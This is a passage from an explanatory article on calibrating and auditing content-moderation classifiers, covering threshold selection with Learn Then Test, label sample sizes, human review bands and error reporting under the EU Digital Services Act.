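With a budget of 15% for the harmful share of allowed prompts, the same threshold made Jev much too strict on WildGuardMix and too lax on Aegis. On WildGuardMix, only 3.3% of the prompts it allowed were harmful, but it allowed only 69% of the harmless ones. On Aegis, 20.8% of the prompts it allowed were harmful. Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 3.4% on WildGuardMix and 18.3% on Aegis.

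Choosing the threshold on labelled data was not enough to stay within the budget. When Messoudi and Mansar took the most permissive threshold that met the budget on a labelled sample, it exceeded the budget on new data 52% of the time, though usually by only a point or two. The chosen threshold is right at the limit in the sample, so chance pushes it over the limit on new data about half the time.

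The preferred method, Learn Then Test, leaves a margin for sampling error. It checks a fixed list of thresholds in order. For each one, it counts the labelled items that the system would allow and the harmful ones among them, then calculates how likely so few harmful items would be if the true harmful share were exactly at the budget, the maximum share permitted. The threshold passes if that probability is at most 10%. The method stops at the first failure and uses the highest threshold that passed. It exceeded the budget in 7.8% of the settings where it produced a usable threshold, but in 129 of 282 settings no threshold passed.

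The test sets make the failures look worse than they would be on a normal platform. In WildGuardMix 44% of the test prompts were harmful, and in Aegis 67%. If 1% of live traffic is harmful, an operator can allow everything and still meet a 15% budget. Realistic budgets are far smaller, which makes them expensive to verify. Even if reviewers find nothing harmful, Learn Then Test needs at least

log(0.1) / log(1 − budget)

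labelled items from below the threshold. That is 45 items for a budget of 5%, 230 for 1% and 2,302 for 0.1%.

### Auditing the scores in a running system

Before an operator relies on a classifier's probabilities, people need to label a sample of live traffic without seeing the scores or the teacher's verdicts. Neither the teacher's labels nor a benchmark can replace this sample. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026), a language model that rated comments for toxicity had an expected calibration error of 0.25 overall and 0.33 on natural traffic. For comments it rated 0.97, the share of human raters who saw toxicity averaged 0.49. Recalibration with isotonic regression cut the error on natural traffic to 0.13. The remaining error may come from differences between natural traffic and the comments used to fit the curve, since a curve fitted to natural traffic should have removed nearly all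 of the error.

The number of labels depends on the precision the operator wants. To estimate a rate p within a margin m, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

items. For a rate of 0.1 and a margin of 0.02, n is about 860. That many messages drawn at random from traffic with a base rate of 1% would include only about nine harmful ones, far too few to check the high scores. The 860 should come from the range of scores around the threshold. Other ranges need samples of their own, and the operator can weight each range by its share of traffic to get overall figures.

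User appeals are a free source of labels for moderation decisions. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the European Union overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested. That isn't the error rate of all decisions, because users choose which ones to contest. Appeals against removals also provide no labels for the harmful posts a platform left up.

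Each language and category needs its own check. With 24 official EU languages and OpenAI's 13 categories, 860 labels for every combination would require nearly 270,000 labels. An operator can reduce that number by fitting one slope for all languages and a separate offset for each, then collecting most of the labels where traffic or potential harm is greatest.

Flag rates also need checking across groups of users, particularly after a threshold changes. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) raised the threshold for several moderation services from 0.5 to 0.7. This reduced the difference in flag rates between demographic groups for Perspective API but increased it for Google's Natural Language API.

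Any new teacher, student or policy calls for a new calibration check. After a change of teacher or student, the operator can rescore recent messages that people have already labelled. A change of policy takes more work because it can make those labels wrong. Changes to the software around a model can also call for a new check. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a model called Laya caught only 6.1% of the hateful posts in one dataset when used directly, but it flagged posts much more readily in a different pipeline.

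Operators can make these checks possible by storing each raw score with the model version, policy version, threshold and action taken. Perspective's users had no version numbers to record. OpenAI's API reference, *Moderations*, lists a dated model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, beside omni-moderation-latest. A developer who requests the dated version can test a successor on stored messages before switching. In the forum thread *New feature*, one user advises logging every moderation result under the developer's own request ID to trace what happened to an item afterwards.

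### Human review of a middle band

Human review adds a third choice. If a review costs r and reviewers are always right, review is the cheapest option when

r / c_miss < p < 1 − r / c_block.

If a wrong block has a loss of 1, a miss 9 and a review 0.2, the system should allow items whose probability of being unsafe is below 0.022, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to reviewers. Review lowers the expected loss at some probabilities as long as the loss per review is below 0.9.

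When reviewers can't handle every item in the review band, the best ones to send them are those nearest the cost threshold. Suppose a miss costs 9, a wrong block costs 1 and a review costs 0.2, which puts the threshold at a probability of 0.1. At that probability, allowing or blocking the item has an expected cost of 0.9, so a review saves 0.7. At 0.5, blocking has an expected cost of 0.5, so a review saves only 0.3. A rule that sends reviewers the items closest to 0.5 therefore wastes effort when a miss is much worse than a wrong block.

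Reviewers make mistakes and disagree, which narrows the band of scores worth sending to human review. Their decisions can also serve as audit labels, but only for scores in that band. The operator still needs labels for some of the items that the system allowed or blocked automatically.

### Uses that need calibration and uses that need only ranking

Some of these decisions depend on the value of the score, while others depend only on the order of the items.

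| Use | What the scores need |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the 500 highest-scoring items each day | Ranking |
| Flagging a fixed share of ordinary traffic, as Anthropic does | Ranking, and a sample of that traffic |
| Blocking when it costs less than allowing | Calibration near the cost threshold |
| Choosing a band for human review | Calibration near both ends of the band |
| Using one cost threshold for several languages | Calibration in each language |
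| Correcting for a new base rate | Calibration at the old base rate |
| Estimating how much harm there is by adding up scores | A correct average |

An operator with plenty of labelled live messages and a fixed ratio for weighing false positives against false negatives does not need calibrated scores. The operator can try each threshold on the labelled messages and keep the one with the lowest weighted error. But that threshold is chosen for one ratio and one base rate, so the operator has to repeat the search when either changes. With calibrated probabilities, a change in the ratio only requires calculating a new threshold from a formula.

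### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The main legal duty to report classifier errors in Europe comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. Since February 17, 2024, online services have had to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year, with exemptions for most small companies. Under Article 15, the report must include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of any automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to break these figures down by official EU language.

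The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets standard templates for transparency reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA). Services must report accuracy, precision and recall in separate rows for each type of moderation system, and explain how they calculated the figures. The first reports in this format covered July to December 2025 and were due by the end of February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026).

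Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures from eight large platforms. The last column of the table is a calculation from their data. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, all measured on the same sample, then the share of harmful items in that sample is

π = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of harmful items |
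|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (user content) | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 74% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |

The platforms can't all have tested on ordinary traffic, since 96% of TikTok's videos are surely not harmful. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, so the reported values are weak evidence of which platform has the better classifier. Snapchat reports a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, which on any single sample would put its accuracy at about 0.88 or higher. The company may have averaged the three figures over different classifiers or countries.

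When harm is rare, a system can have high accuracy and still miss almost all of it. YouTube's automated systems caught 0.15% of the harmful items in user content, yet their accuracy was almost 99%, practically the same as if they had flagged nothing. Trujillo and colleagues report a recall above 0.999 for YouTube's advertisements, so the low recall for user content may reflect an unusual way of counting.

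Figures by language could show that a single threshold works well in one language and badly in another, which is a common sign of uneven calibration. Facebook and Instagram reported all 24 official languages, and X reported seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. (The paper contradicts itself about LinkedIn.)

None of these rules requires calibration. Accuracy, precision and recall describe only the verdicts at the threshold the platform chose. The regulation also gives examples of other indicators that services may describe, such as the false positive rate and the false omission rate (the share of harmful items among those the system lets through), but these are also based on counts of right and wrong verdicts. The European Commission encourages services to publish additional documents about their methods, so a platform could add a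 table of scores and observed rates of harm for each language.
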